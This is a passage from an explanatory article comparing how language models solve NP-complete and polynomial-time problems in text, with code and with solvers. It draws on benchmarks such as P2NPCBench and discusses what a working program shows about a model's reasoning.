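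| Travelling salesman | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Knapsack | 23.1% | 99.6% |
| Inventory planning | 35.6% | 38.1% |

After training, the model with the solver outperformed the text method at every size of the three problems. The gain was less uniform on existing benchmarks. On IndustryOR, a set of realistic planning problems, the model's score rose from 18% to 51% with the solver and from 49% to 55% in text, so text stayed ahead. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's results with a solver much more than its ability to solve the problems in text.

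### Twelve pairs of easy and hard problems

P2NPCBench, the October 2026 benchmark by Sayeedi and colleagues, requires models to choose an algorithm and write it in Python, with no solver to call. It matches 12 NP-complete problems with close relatives that have polynomial-time algorithms. For example, it matches 3-SAT with 2-SAT. It also matches the problem of covering a set with non-overlapping triples to the same problem using pairs.

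The benchmark combines this comparison with rewording. Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem for up to ten rounds to make four other models fail, while automatic checks rejected rewrites that changed the answers. The 2,114 resulting versions average 378 words and never name the problem or its complexity class. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test case.

On average, the 12 models solved 35.4% of the NP-complete versions and 63.8% of the polynomial-time ones. Every model had a lower average on the NP-complete versions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68.4% and 94.4%, respectively.

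These scores measure how well a model chooses and writes an algorithm, not how well it executes one by hand. Even a model that recognises every problem should show part of the gap, because a correct, exact program for an NP-complete problem can still run out of time on large test cases that a polynomial-time algorithm would handle easily.

To test whether time was the main obstacle, Sayeedi and colleagues raised the time limit from one second to ten. Average accuracy on the NP-complete versions rose only from 28.5% to 31.9%. They conclude that most of the programs were wrong or failed to run, rather than just slow. The small gain is weak evidence for this by itself, because a correct exhaustive search could fail at both limits. If its running time doubles with each extra node, ten times as long is enough for only about three more nodes.

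The breakdown of the failed test cases is stronger evidence. For NP-complete problems, an estimated 44% of failures were crashes, 33% were wrong answers and 23% were timeouts. Nearly half of the crashes came from syntax or indentation errors, typically because the code was cut off or had ordinary prose mixed into it. Some of these failures may therefore be due more to running out of tokens than to choosing a bad algorithm. Other failures do point to the algorithm, since some programs used a greedy rule that worked on small test cases but failed on larger or more awkward ones.

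Between the original wording and the last rewrite, average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 41.9% on the NP-complete problems and from 86.0% to 56.4% on the polynomial-time ones. On 2-SAT, it fell by almost 49 points. The models had evidently relied on familiar wording even for problems with well-known fast algorithms.

These drops probably overstate the effect of ordinary rewording, since the rewriting process selected for versions that models failed. The polynomial-time problems also went through more rounds of rewriting on average (6.6 compared with 5.0), which may be why accuracy fell more on them. Some rewrites may also have been faulty. Human readers checked a sample of 480 and judged that 4.2% had changed the task or introduced an error. The team removed those, but the readers did not check the rewrites outside the sample.

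### What a working program shows

One view is that a model that writes a working program has the algorithm, and that it fails in text only because executing the algorithm there is tedious. Lawsen argued this using programs for the Tower of Hanoi. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) supports a related claim, that models use code for more than arithmetic. The paper classified how a model called TRICE-30B used code on competition problems the model had solved. TRICE-30B used code more often to explore, for instance by working out small cases to find a pattern, than just to calculate precisely. The paper also argues that imitating a long search in text wastes space and makes errors more likely.

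The opposing view is that solving a problem with code shows only that a model can call on an algorithm. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that using tools is a form of reasoning. But it bars code from its tests on the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, on the grounds that an external search could solve the puzzle without the model planning ahead or keeping track of the tiles. No model solved any puzzles in the version of the test that listed the valid moves and the model's previous move.

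An experiment in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested whether having a working program helps models that cannot run it. Two reasoning models first completed a step of a task by writing and running code. They were then told that they could no longer run anything, though the successful program and its output stayed in view. Accuracy stayed near chance, at 0.4% or lower, even when the models had opportunities to revise their answers, which shows that they could write a suitable procedure but could not carry it out in text.

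A program is better evidence of what a model knows when the model wrote more of the algorithm itself. A model that calls Gurobi has to describe the problem correctly but doesn't need to know how Gurobi searches, so its success is good evidence that it understood the instance and little evidence that it knows a search procedure. If a model writes the search itself and the program works on new instances of every size tested, luck is an unlikely explanation. The model could still have memorised the program, which is why it matters to test reworded problems too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on disguised NP-complete problems, which is hard to attribute to recognising textbook wording.

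On hard travelling salesman instances, DeepSeek-V3.2 found the shortest trip 44% of the time using Python without a solver, but 2% of the time in text. Since it could write programs that solved many of these instances, its failures in text can't all come from lacking a method. They could come from mistakes in carrying out the steps, from too little room to write, or from its switch to a rule of thumb on larger instances.
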